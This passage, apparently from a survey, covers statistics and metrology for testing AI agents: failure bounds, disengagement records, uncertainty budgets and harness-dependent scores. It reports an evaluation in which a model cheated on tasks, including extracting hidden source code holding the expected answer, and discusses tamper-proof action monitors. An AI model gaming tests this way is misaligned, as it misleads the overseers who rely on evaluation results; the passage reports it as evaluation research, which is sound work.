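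The paper's second finding, that cumulative movement over the whole conversation protects a model, is doubtful. The total grows with every turn, so longer conversations have larger totals whether or not movement helps. The paper's risk groups are also evidence against it. The high-risk group, defined as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative movement, failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

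The study compared Cox models, which multiply the hazard by a factor, with accelerated failure time models, which stretch or shorten the time to failure. The accelerated failure time models ranked conversations slightly better, with a concordance index of up to 0.874 against 0.868 (0.5 is chance). They also appeared to halve the prediction error, from an average Brier score of 0.34 to about 0.18, but part of that gain looks artificial. One of these models has a Brier score of 0.000 in the last round, which would require perfect predictions. A model that always predicted failure by round 8 would get this score if the calculation counted conversations that reached the limit as failures.

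Li and colleagues also built an alarm that estimates the risk of a wrong answer within the next two turns. In 140 test conversations, it warned before 76% of the 88 failures, typically two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of the 52 conversations without a failure. A simpler alarm based only on changes in meaning warned before 62% of the failures and had a false alarm rate of 32%.

Like an accelerated test, the benchmark puts far more pressure on a model than most users do. Nearly nine in ten of the alarm's alerts were correct on the benchmark. If only 5% of ordinary conversations failed and the alarm kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alert in six would be correct.

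### What a test without failures can prove

A team may run its agent many times without a single failure. If the true failure probability is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. To support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 runs, the team needs about 300,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000.

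Such a test is also hard to pass. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 2.8 million. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) develops methods for planning tests of systems that fail repeatedly, using records from road tests.

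The runs must also be representative of the agent's real work. If the team runs 300 tasks 1,000 times each and every run succeeds, the agent could still always fail on up to about 1% of real requests, because the 300,000 runs cover only 300 different tasks.

The checker's accuracy matters as much as the number of runs. If the checker misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If it wrongly reports a failure in one run in 10,000, people will have to investigate about 30 false failures in 300,000 runs. Language-model judges with error rates of several per cent are far too inaccurate unless something else confirms their verdicts.

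### Failures per mile

Monitoring continues the test under real conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend that every tool call and external message pass through a separate program that the agent cannot change. This program could record the action, pause it, ask a person or block it, depending on how severe the risk is. The company can then measure how many severe actions get through, how many alarms are false, and how long it takes to contain a failure. It can run the drift tests described earlier at the same time.

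*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) treats failures as events that occur over time and traces them to the environment, the data and the algorithm. To compare failures between periods, we need to divide each count by the exposure, which for the refund agent is the number of requests it handled. If the agent makes 12 wrong payments in 4,000 requests in March and 18 in 9,000 in April, its failure rate falls from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the number of failures rises.

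The unit of exposure can also change the conclusion. Suppose an update doubles the agent's tool calls per request, but the same number of requests go wrong. Failures per tool call would halve, although customers would notice no difference in how often their requests fail.

The best public example comes from self-driving cars. California lets companies test these cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat and requires them to report mileage and disengagements, which occur when the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed 479 disengagements in four companies' cars from December 2017 to November 2019. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same records by month.

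For company $m$ in month $t$, Pan and colleagues model the number of disengagements $N_{mt}$ as

$$N_{mt} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}\bigl(x_{mt}\,e^{\alpha_m + \beta_m t}\bigr),$$

where $x_{mt}$ is the number of miles driven. The term $\alpha_m$ sets the company's initial rate per mile. The slope $\beta_m$ shows how the rate changes, since each month multiplies it by $e^{\beta_m}$. A negative slope means fewer disengagements per mile.

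A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but real counts often vary more, which statisticians call overdispersion. To measure it, Pan and colleagues compare each observed count $y$ with the model's prediction $\hat\mu$:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{\text{degrees of freedom}}\sum\frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\mu}.$$

The result should be about 1 if the Poisson model is right. If it is larger, they multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{\phi}$.

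| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Slope | $\phi$ | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Waymo has the most disengagements but the lowest rate. Zoox has about a quarter as many, at seven times the rate.

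Before the correction, Waymo's slope of −0.021 has a standard error of 0.011, which is borderline evidence of improvement. The correction raises the standard error to 0.016. With a coverage factor of 2, the change over the whole period could be anything from a 70% fall to a 29% rise, so the record is not enough to show that Waymo improved. The slopes for Cruise and Pony AI remain clearly negative. Zoox drove so few miles that its rate could have more than halved or more than tripled.

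Hong and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about Waymo, finding that its rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles. The two studies fitted different curves. Under Hong and colleagues' published parameters, Waymo's best standard curve rises for about eight months and then falls, which a single slope cannot fit. This poor fit may also account for some of the overdispersion. However, none of the three standard curves they used can keep rising indefinitely, which makes a finding of improvement more likely. A more flexible curve showed the same general trend, with more variation.

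Pony AI's disengagement rate per mile fell, but in roughly the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day. The early figures may therefore reflect those two cars or their routes more than the company's technology.

Disengagements are an imperfect measure of failure. A cautious driver takes over more often, and a dangerous manoeuvre isn't counted if nobody takes over. Definitions also differ: *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) defines a disengagement as any exit from automated mode, whereas the California rules include only certain safety-related exits. The paper also simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and counted the cases that would have ended in contact. This count is closer to a measure of harm, though it depends on the simulation. Pan and colleagues advise against adding collisions to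 disengagements because collisions are rarer and more severe.

### Correcting faults and comparing rates

Engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to link each failure to its cause and its repair. For an AI system, the repair could be retraining, a new prompt, narrower permissions or a stricter check. Comparing failure rates before and after the repair shows whether it worked.

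Suppose the refund agent makes 30 wrong payments in 10,000 requests. The company changes the prompt, and the agent makes 18 in the next 10,000. The rate has fallen by 40%. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{18}} = 0.30,$$

so with a coverage factor of 2, the new rate could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.09 times the old one. If the counts vary twice as much as a Poisson model predicts, the range widens to 0.26 to 1.39. The company would need about 27,000 requests in each period before a 40% fall became clear.

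Timing can also make a repair look more effective than it was. Companies tend to make repairs after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better even without the repair. It is fairer to compare the new version's results with those from a longer earlier period, or to send some requests to the old version and some to the new one at the same time.

When a team repeats the cycle of finding and fixing faults, the failure rate should fall, which engineers call reliability growth. Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, applied growth models from software engineering to an image classifier. The models describe the expected number of failures found by time $t$:

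$$m(t) = \omega\sum_{l=1}^{t}\Bigl[1-(1-h(l))^{g_l}\Bigr]\prod_{s=1}^{l-1}(1-h(s))^{g_s}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the total number of failures that unlimited testing would find, and $h(l)$ is the chance of finding each remaining failure in interval $l$. The exponent $g$ adjusts this chance for conditions such as the strength of an attack. With 100 failures to find, a 10% chance in each interval and $g = 1$, testers would expect to find 10 in the first interval, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. If $g$ were 2 in the first interval, they would expect to find 19 there.

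The classifier was a neural network that Zheng and colleagues trained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Its initial accuracy was around 70%. They altered images from the other 10,000 with two kinds of attack, which add noise designed to cause mistakes, and mixed them with clean images. They then counted the network's mistakes, retrained it on the mixture and repeated the cycle, for example 30 times. The attacks first lowered accuracy, which then recovered and improved as retraining continued.

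Growth models that included conditions such as attack strength tracked the mistakes better than models without those conditions. The study fitted each model to 90% of the records and predicted the remaining 10%. If the intervals were the 30 rounds, that would leave only three to predict, so the study is a modest test of forecasting.

The analogy with software is also loose. Fixing a bug removes it, but retraining a network to classify one image correctly can make it misclassify another, and new attacks can create new failures, so there may be no fixed total $\omega$. In Zheng and colleagues' description, the later rounds appear to draw on the same 10,000 images that the network has already retrained on, so some of the recovery could be memorisation. The study shows how the network responds to this sequence of attacks and retraining, but it doesn't relate the attacks to normal use, so a user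 cannot derive an everyday failure rate from it.

### When a change makes evidence expire

Every calculation so far treats the system as unchanged during each period. Pan and colleagues therefore say that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use. When the prompt, model, tools or workflow changes, the team has to record the change and retest whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

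Suppose an agent completes 300,000 clean runs, the company edits its prompt, and the new version completes another 500 clean runs. Those 500 runs alone put an upper limit of 0.6% on the new version's failure rate. Including the old runs would bring the limit back to one in 100,000, but this assumes that the edit did no harm, which is what the company wants to find out.

If every change restarts the count, however, a frequently updated agent can never support a claim of a very low failure rate. A company that handles 10,000 requests a week and changes its agent weekly can show only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000, even if it sees no failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 30 weeks with no changes and no failures.

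The failure mode table partly solves this problem by helping a team decide what to retest. If an agent gets a new payment tool, the team needs to test again for double payments but may not need to retest how the agent reads the returns policy. This saves work but relies on the team's judgement about which parts affect one another.

A company can also make its most important claim depend on something that seldom changes. For example, a simple program that rejects any refund above \$200 per order can stay the same through many model updates. The company can test it thoroughly once and then claim that no order receives more than \$200, whatever the agent does, as long as every payment goes through that program. The program does not prevent wrong refunds within the limit.

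Agents that keep memories or modify themselves can change without any action by their developers. When a self-modifying system retains an update, Pan and colleagues recommend treating that update as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests and a comparison of failure rates. They also recommend that a person confirm important changes. If an agent updates itself many times a day, each version would have very little exposure.

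### Incident lists and the missing agent records

Lists of incidents are much easier to find than failure records that include exposure. The AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports, had 878 entries when Zheng and colleagues consulted it in December 2024. An earlier team analysed 126 incidents and classified 72 as reliability problems, 29 of which involved death or injury.

This does not mean that 40% of AI failures hurt people, because journalists seldom report harmless mistakes. The lists also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported. The number of entries could double in a year because the systems got worse, because people used them twice as much, or because people reported more of their failures. The lists are still useful for finding causes to put in a failure mode table.

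Zheng and colleagues' DR-AIR repository collects data for reliability research, including the California and CIFAR-10 records, but has no data on language-model agents. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reported that the literature still lacked a long-term field record of agent failures that included exposure. Recent benchmarks provide detailed records of agent runs, but with simulated tasks or artificial faults. The hourly monitoring of hosted models described earlier records exposure in endpoint-years, but it counts model changes, not agent failures.

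A useful field record would list each failure with its severity, the version of every component and the repair that followed, along with the number of requests, task-hours or tool calls over the same period. Companies that run agents may already have much of this in their logs. Hong and colleagues note that manufacturers usually keep reliability data private because it is sensitive. The California figures are public because the state made reporting them a condition of testing on its roads.

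## Traceability, reference standards and uncertainty budgets for agent tests

If companies published failure records for their agents, the failure rates would be comparable only when the companies had counted the same failures over the same kind of use. Agent tests already have this problem. Two careful laboratories can test the same agent and report success rates of 63% and 99%, and you can't tell from the numbers alone whether either made a mistake.

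### What the laboratories would have to share

Two laboratories that weigh the same steel bar get comparable results because both can trace them to the kilogram. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which covers measurement in automated research, writes an instrument's reading as

$$z = g(q, s, e) + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the true quantity, $s$ the state of the instrument, $e$ the environment and $\varepsilon$ the error. In an agent test, $z$ is the score and $q$ might be the agent's success rate on some population of tasks. The harness and the judge belong to $s$. Websites that the agent visits and the load on the supplier's servers belong to $e$. Scores from two laboratories are comparable if $s$ and $e$ are the same in both, or if the laboratories know how the score depends on them.

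| Requirement | Weighing a steel bar | Testing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined measurand | Mass of the bar | Success rate of a named version on a named population of tasks, with rules for attempts, limits and cheating |
| Reference | Certified weight | Tasks with independently verified answers |
| Specified instrument | Balance and weighing procedure | Harness, simulated tools, judge and the judge's instructions |
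| Uncertainty budget | Weights, balance, air buoyancy, scatter | Tasks, runs, judge, harness |
| Competence check | Outside assessment of the laboratory | Outside assessment of the laboratory |
| Comparison between laboratories | Several laboratories weigh one bar | Several laboratories test one frozen agent |

The reference is the hardest of these to supply. Tasks with verified answers are the closest equivalent to a certified weight, but verification takes a lot of work, as the 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench showed. Even a perfect task set only supports comparisons between laboratories that use it.

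### One agent with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every supplier, and the model has to write any information it will need later in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The scores also depend on the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

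| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap, since the two harnesses' scores at max effort are 62.7% and 98.6%. Without a stated harness and effort, "GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could be anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. This is definitional uncertainty, which playing more games would not reduce.

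No single correction converts one harness's scores into the other's, because changing from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter multiplies the score by 1.6 at max effort and by 5.6 at low effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

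ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with its supplier's own features. News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score, whereas the mismatched figures suggest about thirteen times.

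The human reference on this benchmark also depends on how it is defined. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who gave up on the level, so a typical person might need more actions than it implies.

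ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses with clear labels. This solves the problem here because each labelled score has a definite meaning.

### One agent with three time horizons

A label is less effective when someone has to interpret each run. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

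| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules. This may understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures its ability to get a passing mark. The measured time horizon then becomes very long, perhaps because copying a hidden answer doesn't necessarily take more skill on a 20-hour task than on a 20-minute one.

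Leaving the attempts out assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the interval hardly constrains the answer.

The interval for the standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither 71 nor 270 because it was calculated with the scoring rule held fixed. A reader who saw only that interval would badly underestimate how much the result depends on the rule.

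Two laboratories that both count cheating as failure can still disagree about which runs contain it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined automatic detectors of agent behaviour on synthetic arithmetic and chemistry tasks, and found that their outputs could be correct under their own rules and still misrepresent what the agent did. Suppose a detector flags every run in which the agent opens a file containing the answers. It will correctly flag an agent that opened the file by accident and then solved the task itself, but counting that run as cheating would be a mistake. METR also notes that the harness's prompts and the exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats.

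METR considers 270 hours far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and it does not regard any of the three figures as robust. METR based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

### A worked uncertainty budget

Once the laboratories have fixed the harness and the scoring rules, they can estimate the remaining uncertainty. The GUM method, which *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) also describes, starts from a formula. For an agent's success rate $Y$, a simple version is

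$$Y = X + \delta_{\text{tasks}} + \delta_{\text{passes}} + \delta_{\text{judge}} + \delta_{\text{harness}},$$

where $X$ is the observed score and each $\delta$ is an unknown correction with an estimated value of zero.

Suppose a laboratory tests the customer-service agent once on each of 200 tasks, with one judge and one harness, and the score is 80%. Its budget, with invented figures, might look like this:

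| Source | Standard uncertainty, points | Share of variance | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | 2.8 | 36% | Type A, from the 200 results |
| Differences between whole passes through the tasks | 1 | 5% | Type A, from earlier repeated passes |
| Judge | 3 | 41% | Type B, from a published comparison of judges |
| Implementation of the harness | 2 | 18% | Type B, from estimated limits |

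The combined standard uncertainty is

$$u_c = \sqrt{2.8^2 + 1^2 + 3^2 + 2^2} = 4.7\ \text{points},$$

so with a coverage factor of 2, the result is 80% ± 9.3 points.

The entry for passes covers only changes that affect many tasks at once, such as a fault on the supplier's servers that day. The 2.8 points already include the randomness of individual attempts.

The laboratory used only one judge and one harness, so it can't calculate their entries from its own scores. For the harness, it might believe that another team's implementation of the same specification would move the score by at most 3.5 points either way. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is $3.5/\sqrt{3} = 2.0$ points. The two Type B entries make up 60% of the variance, so the budget depends heavily on how accurate they are. If the judge entry should have been 5 points instead of 3, the expanded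 uncertainty would be 12.3 points.

Adding the squares also assumes that the four effects are independent. A harness that truncates long transcripts could make the judge more lenient, because the judge would not see some of the agent's mistakes. A correlation of 0.5 between the judge and harness effects would raise the expanded uncertainty to 10.6 points, and a correlation of 1 would raise it to 11.6.

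Under the GUM, the laboratory first corrects the score for any known bias, then includes the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. Suppose labelled transcripts show that the judge passes one failed task in ten and never rejects a completed one. A score of 80% then corresponds to a true completion rate of $(0.80 - 0.10)/0.90 \approx 78\%$. If nobody has labelled any transcripts, the bias remains in the result and does not appear in the budget.

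An uncertainty budget also cannot make up for an undefined measurand. Treating the choice between ARC Prize's harnesses as a source of uncertainty, with every score from 62.7% to 99.9% equally likely, would give a result of 81% ± 21 points. That interval extends past 100%, and Astra did not score 81% at any setting.

Laboratories can better estimate the harness entry in an uncertainty budget by deliberately changing the harness. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, software that does this. A researcher specifies a baseline and alternative conditions that each replace one component, such as the memory, the system prompt or the tools. TRACE runs every condition repeatedly and records in detail what the agent received and did.

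Changing one component at a time can miss interactions. Astra scores 17.5% with the Standard harness at low effort. Changing only the harness adds 80.5 points, and changing only the effort to max adds 45.2. Adding both gains to the baseline predicts 143%, but the actual score with both changes is 98.6%. The laboratory therefore also needs to test some combinations of changes.

### Competence checks and comparisons between laboratories

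An uncertainty budget is a laboratory's own claim, so other people need a way to check it. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to validate their methods, evaluate uncertainty, establish traceability and act impartially. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against this standard.

Impartiality is a practical problem for agent tests because evaluators often depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

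The direct check is for several laboratories to measure the same object. In a common scheme, a coordinator sends out an object with a reference value $x_{\text{ref}}$. Each laboratory reports its own value $x_{\text{lab}}$, both values have expanded uncertainties $U$, and the coordinator calculates

$$E_n = \frac{x_{\text{lab}} - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2 + U_{\text{ref}}^2}}.$$

An $E_n$ between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. Suppose the reference value for an agent is 80% ± 4 points and a laboratory reports 70%. If the laboratory claims an uncertainty of ± 5 points, $E_n$ is −1.6 and the laboratory fails. If it claims ± 9.3 points, $E_n$ is −0.99 and it just passes. A laboratory can therefore pass by reporting a large uncertainty, but its customers can see that its results are imprecise.

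The object circulated among the laboratories has to stay the same, which rules out a hosted model that the supplier might update. An open-weight model with a saved copy of its software and tools would be better. A reference value is harder to find. The coordinator could use the average of the participating laboratories' results, but if they all use the same lenient judge, the average will be too high and every laboratory will pass.

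The size of a meaningful difference between two laboratories' scores also depends on how much of the test setup they share. If both have the uncertainty budget above but use separate tasks, judges and harness implementations, their scores can differ by up to 13.2 points and still be compatible. If they share the tasks and the judge, and two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.6, the limit falls to about 8.1 points. Sharing makes it easier to detect a difference between the laboratories, but it also hides the judge's errors, because they affect both laboratories' scores.

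National institutes have started to run joint tests through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first, a pilot exercise, members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results, according to Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The published findings cover the testing process, not the model's performance.

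The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the network's third exercise, which tested agents on subjects including fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). UK AISI says the exercise was meant to advance the science of agent evaluation and work towards common best practices.

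Joint testing exercises help laboratories agree on methods, which is a necessary first step, but they don't check each laboratory's claimed uncertainty. They also involve few laboratories. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) states that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. With only three results, a standard deviation between laboratories would itself be uncertain by about 50%.

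### A metrological design for clinical AI

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes building measurement into the design of a medical system. The proposed system has four layers and 16 metrics, three for each layer and four for the whole system.

| Layer | Role | One of its metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic core | Applies explicit clinical rules | Share of clinical scenarios that the rules cover |
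| AI assistant | Checks the rules' output against the patient's circumstances | Share of responses that stay stable when someone rewords the input |
| Tiered escalation | Sends doubtful cases from cheap models to stronger ones | Share of escalations that really needed a stronger model |
| Human supervision | Reviews unresolved and high-risk cases | Share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes |
| Whole system | Combines the layers | Share of outputs with a complete evidence trail |

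The system gains authority in three stages. At first it only monitors and raises alerts. Once there is evidence that it is reliable, it can recommend actions for people to review. Later it can act directly, under supervision, in a few defined situations.

Zabolotnii and colleagues match each part of this design to a metrological idea. Test cases with known answers correspond to calibration standards, the system's permitted uses to an instrument's measuring range, and regular retesting to recalibration. They also say the GUM's method for propagating uncertainty maps naturally onto the layers, but they don't work through an example.

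A small example shows what this would involve. Suppose a cheap model flags 90% of critical patient messages, with a standard uncertainty of 3 points, and a stronger model confirms 95% of the flagged ones, with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. Together they catch $0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%$. If the two estimates are independent, the law of propagation gives

$$u_c = \sqrt{(0.95 \times 3)^2 + (0.90 \times 2)^2} = 3.4\ \text{points}.$$

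As in any pipeline, the 95% has to come from messages that the first model flagged. Other parts of the design don't fit the law. Escalating a case is a yes-or-no decision, so the analyst would need separate formulas for each outcome, as with predicted classes.

Two of the analogies that Zabolotnii and colleagues draw with metrology are too loose. They equate a complete evidence trail with metrological traceability. A trail that links a recommendation to a patient's blood test lets a doctor check the recommendation, but it need not include a reference standard or any uncertainties. They also call a model's calibration error a direct analogue of an instrument's systematic error. A user can subtract a systematic error because it has a direction, but the usual calibration error doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

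Some of the metrics are also ambiguous. If doctors change only 2% of the system's outputs, the outputs may be good, or the doctors may trust them too much. The paper cites evidence that clinicians and patients overestimate confident answers. To tell the two apart, a hospital could insert known errors and count how many the doctors catch.

The proposal specifies what to measure but leaves validation and acceptable limits for later work. It reports no measurements, so there is no evidence yet that the 16 metrics predict safer care. Zabolotnii is also the first author of TRACE, another 2026 proposal, which presents a metrologically grounded engineering framework for agents in operationally critical domains. It is separate from the testing software of the same name.

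### What public bodies have issued

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs an online catalogue of AI metrics and measurement methods. Each entry gives a short definition, the aspects of trustworthiness involved, the development stages at which the metric applies, and references. Anyone can submit an entry, and reviews are public. NIST states that listing a method does not imply endorsement or validation.

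The definitions are too brief to make results comparable. The entry for ARC-AGI describes a series of reasoning benchmarks with public and private tasks but doesn't specify a harness, so two laboratories could follow it and report 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. Metrics with similar names can also measure different things. The catalogue defines "compliance rate" as the percentage of prompts that a model complies with, so a model that obeys every harmful request scores 100%. The same model would score badly on the Princeton team's compliance metric, which is the share of runs that break no rule.

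NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes a second project, which automatically checks the citations in an agent's report by comparing each claim with trusted documents that people have selected. One probe checks whether the source supports the claim, another whether the text conveys the source's full message, and a third whether the source is strong enough evidence. The verdicts and their reasons go into an audit trail.

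The test uses the document collection as its reference, which is a clearer foundation than a judge's general opinion. However, each probe is a language model following written criteria, so it makes errors too. Until someone measures its error rates on citations with known faults, the audit trail contains verdicts with no stated uncertainty. The probes also test only whether claims have support, so they don't cover an agent's actions, such as issuing refunds.

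NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which was open for comment until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations use the framework's four-stage method to build their own assessments instead of relying on one standard test. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* says that "Events" and "Tools" collect data on chosen areas of measurement, called "Blocks", and that the method can be adapted to agents.

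A customised test is more likely to measure what an organisation cares about, but its scores are harder to compare with other organisations' scores. If a bank and a hospital each design their own test of the same agent, their scores refer to different measurands. They could reduce the problem by adding a few shared tasks, run on the same harness, to their tests.

NIST is also working to make testing practices more uniform. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a separate draft for tests of language models and agents, and acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. In another project, a pilot, NIST is preparing "zero drafts", early texts that it can submit to standards organisations. The draft on testing was still an outline when NIST described the pilot.

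The UK's National Physical Laboratory approaches the subject through uncertainty. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) reviews the laboratory's research and discusses how a body could certify AI systems against the characteristics of trustworthiness. The laboratory's framework for classifiers, described earlier, goes further than the NIST documents by giving formulas for uncertainty and applying them to real data. Nobody has yet done the same for a complete agent test with tools, a judge and a changing environment.

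### Whether trustworthiness can have a unit

A sceptic could argue that better laboratories won't help because trustworthiness isn't a measurable property. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an ISO/IEC vocabulary defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and adds that the relevant characteristics depend on the system and its use. For example, a customer expects a quick refund, while the company's auditor expects an identity check that slows it down. No reference object represents both expectations, and there is no natural way to weigh a point of calibration error against a broken rule.

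In an undated draft plan for evaluating AI, NIST similarly doubts that anyone can develop a single meaningful metric or method, because applications, settings and properties of interest vary so much.

The usual reply is to stop using a single number. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) rejects a universal trust score as too crude and proposes profiles of several measurements, which institutions interpret according to the consequences in their own field. Two laboratories can both try to measure a quantity much narrower than trustworthiness, such as the share of English refund requests under \$500 that a given agent version completes correctly with a given harness.

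Metrology has precedents for measuring quantities without a natural unit, such as hardness. In a Rockwell test, a laboratory presses a specified tip into a metal with a specified force and converts the depth of the dent into a number. This procedure defines the quantity. Laboratories check their machines with certified blocks. Rockwell scales use different tips and forces, and conversions between them are only approximate, so engineers always state the scale. ARC Prize similarly labels its harnesses, but the comparison is limited because developers can train new models on published tasks, whereas a metal block stays the same for years.

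Narrow measurands make results comparable, but people may still be measuring the wrong things. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that an agent's benchmark result is incomplete without evidence that raters agree, evidence that any simulation is realistic, and a reason for choosing the metric. It also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A profile built from those benchmarks could include a full uncertainty budget for every entry and still contain nothing about these risks.
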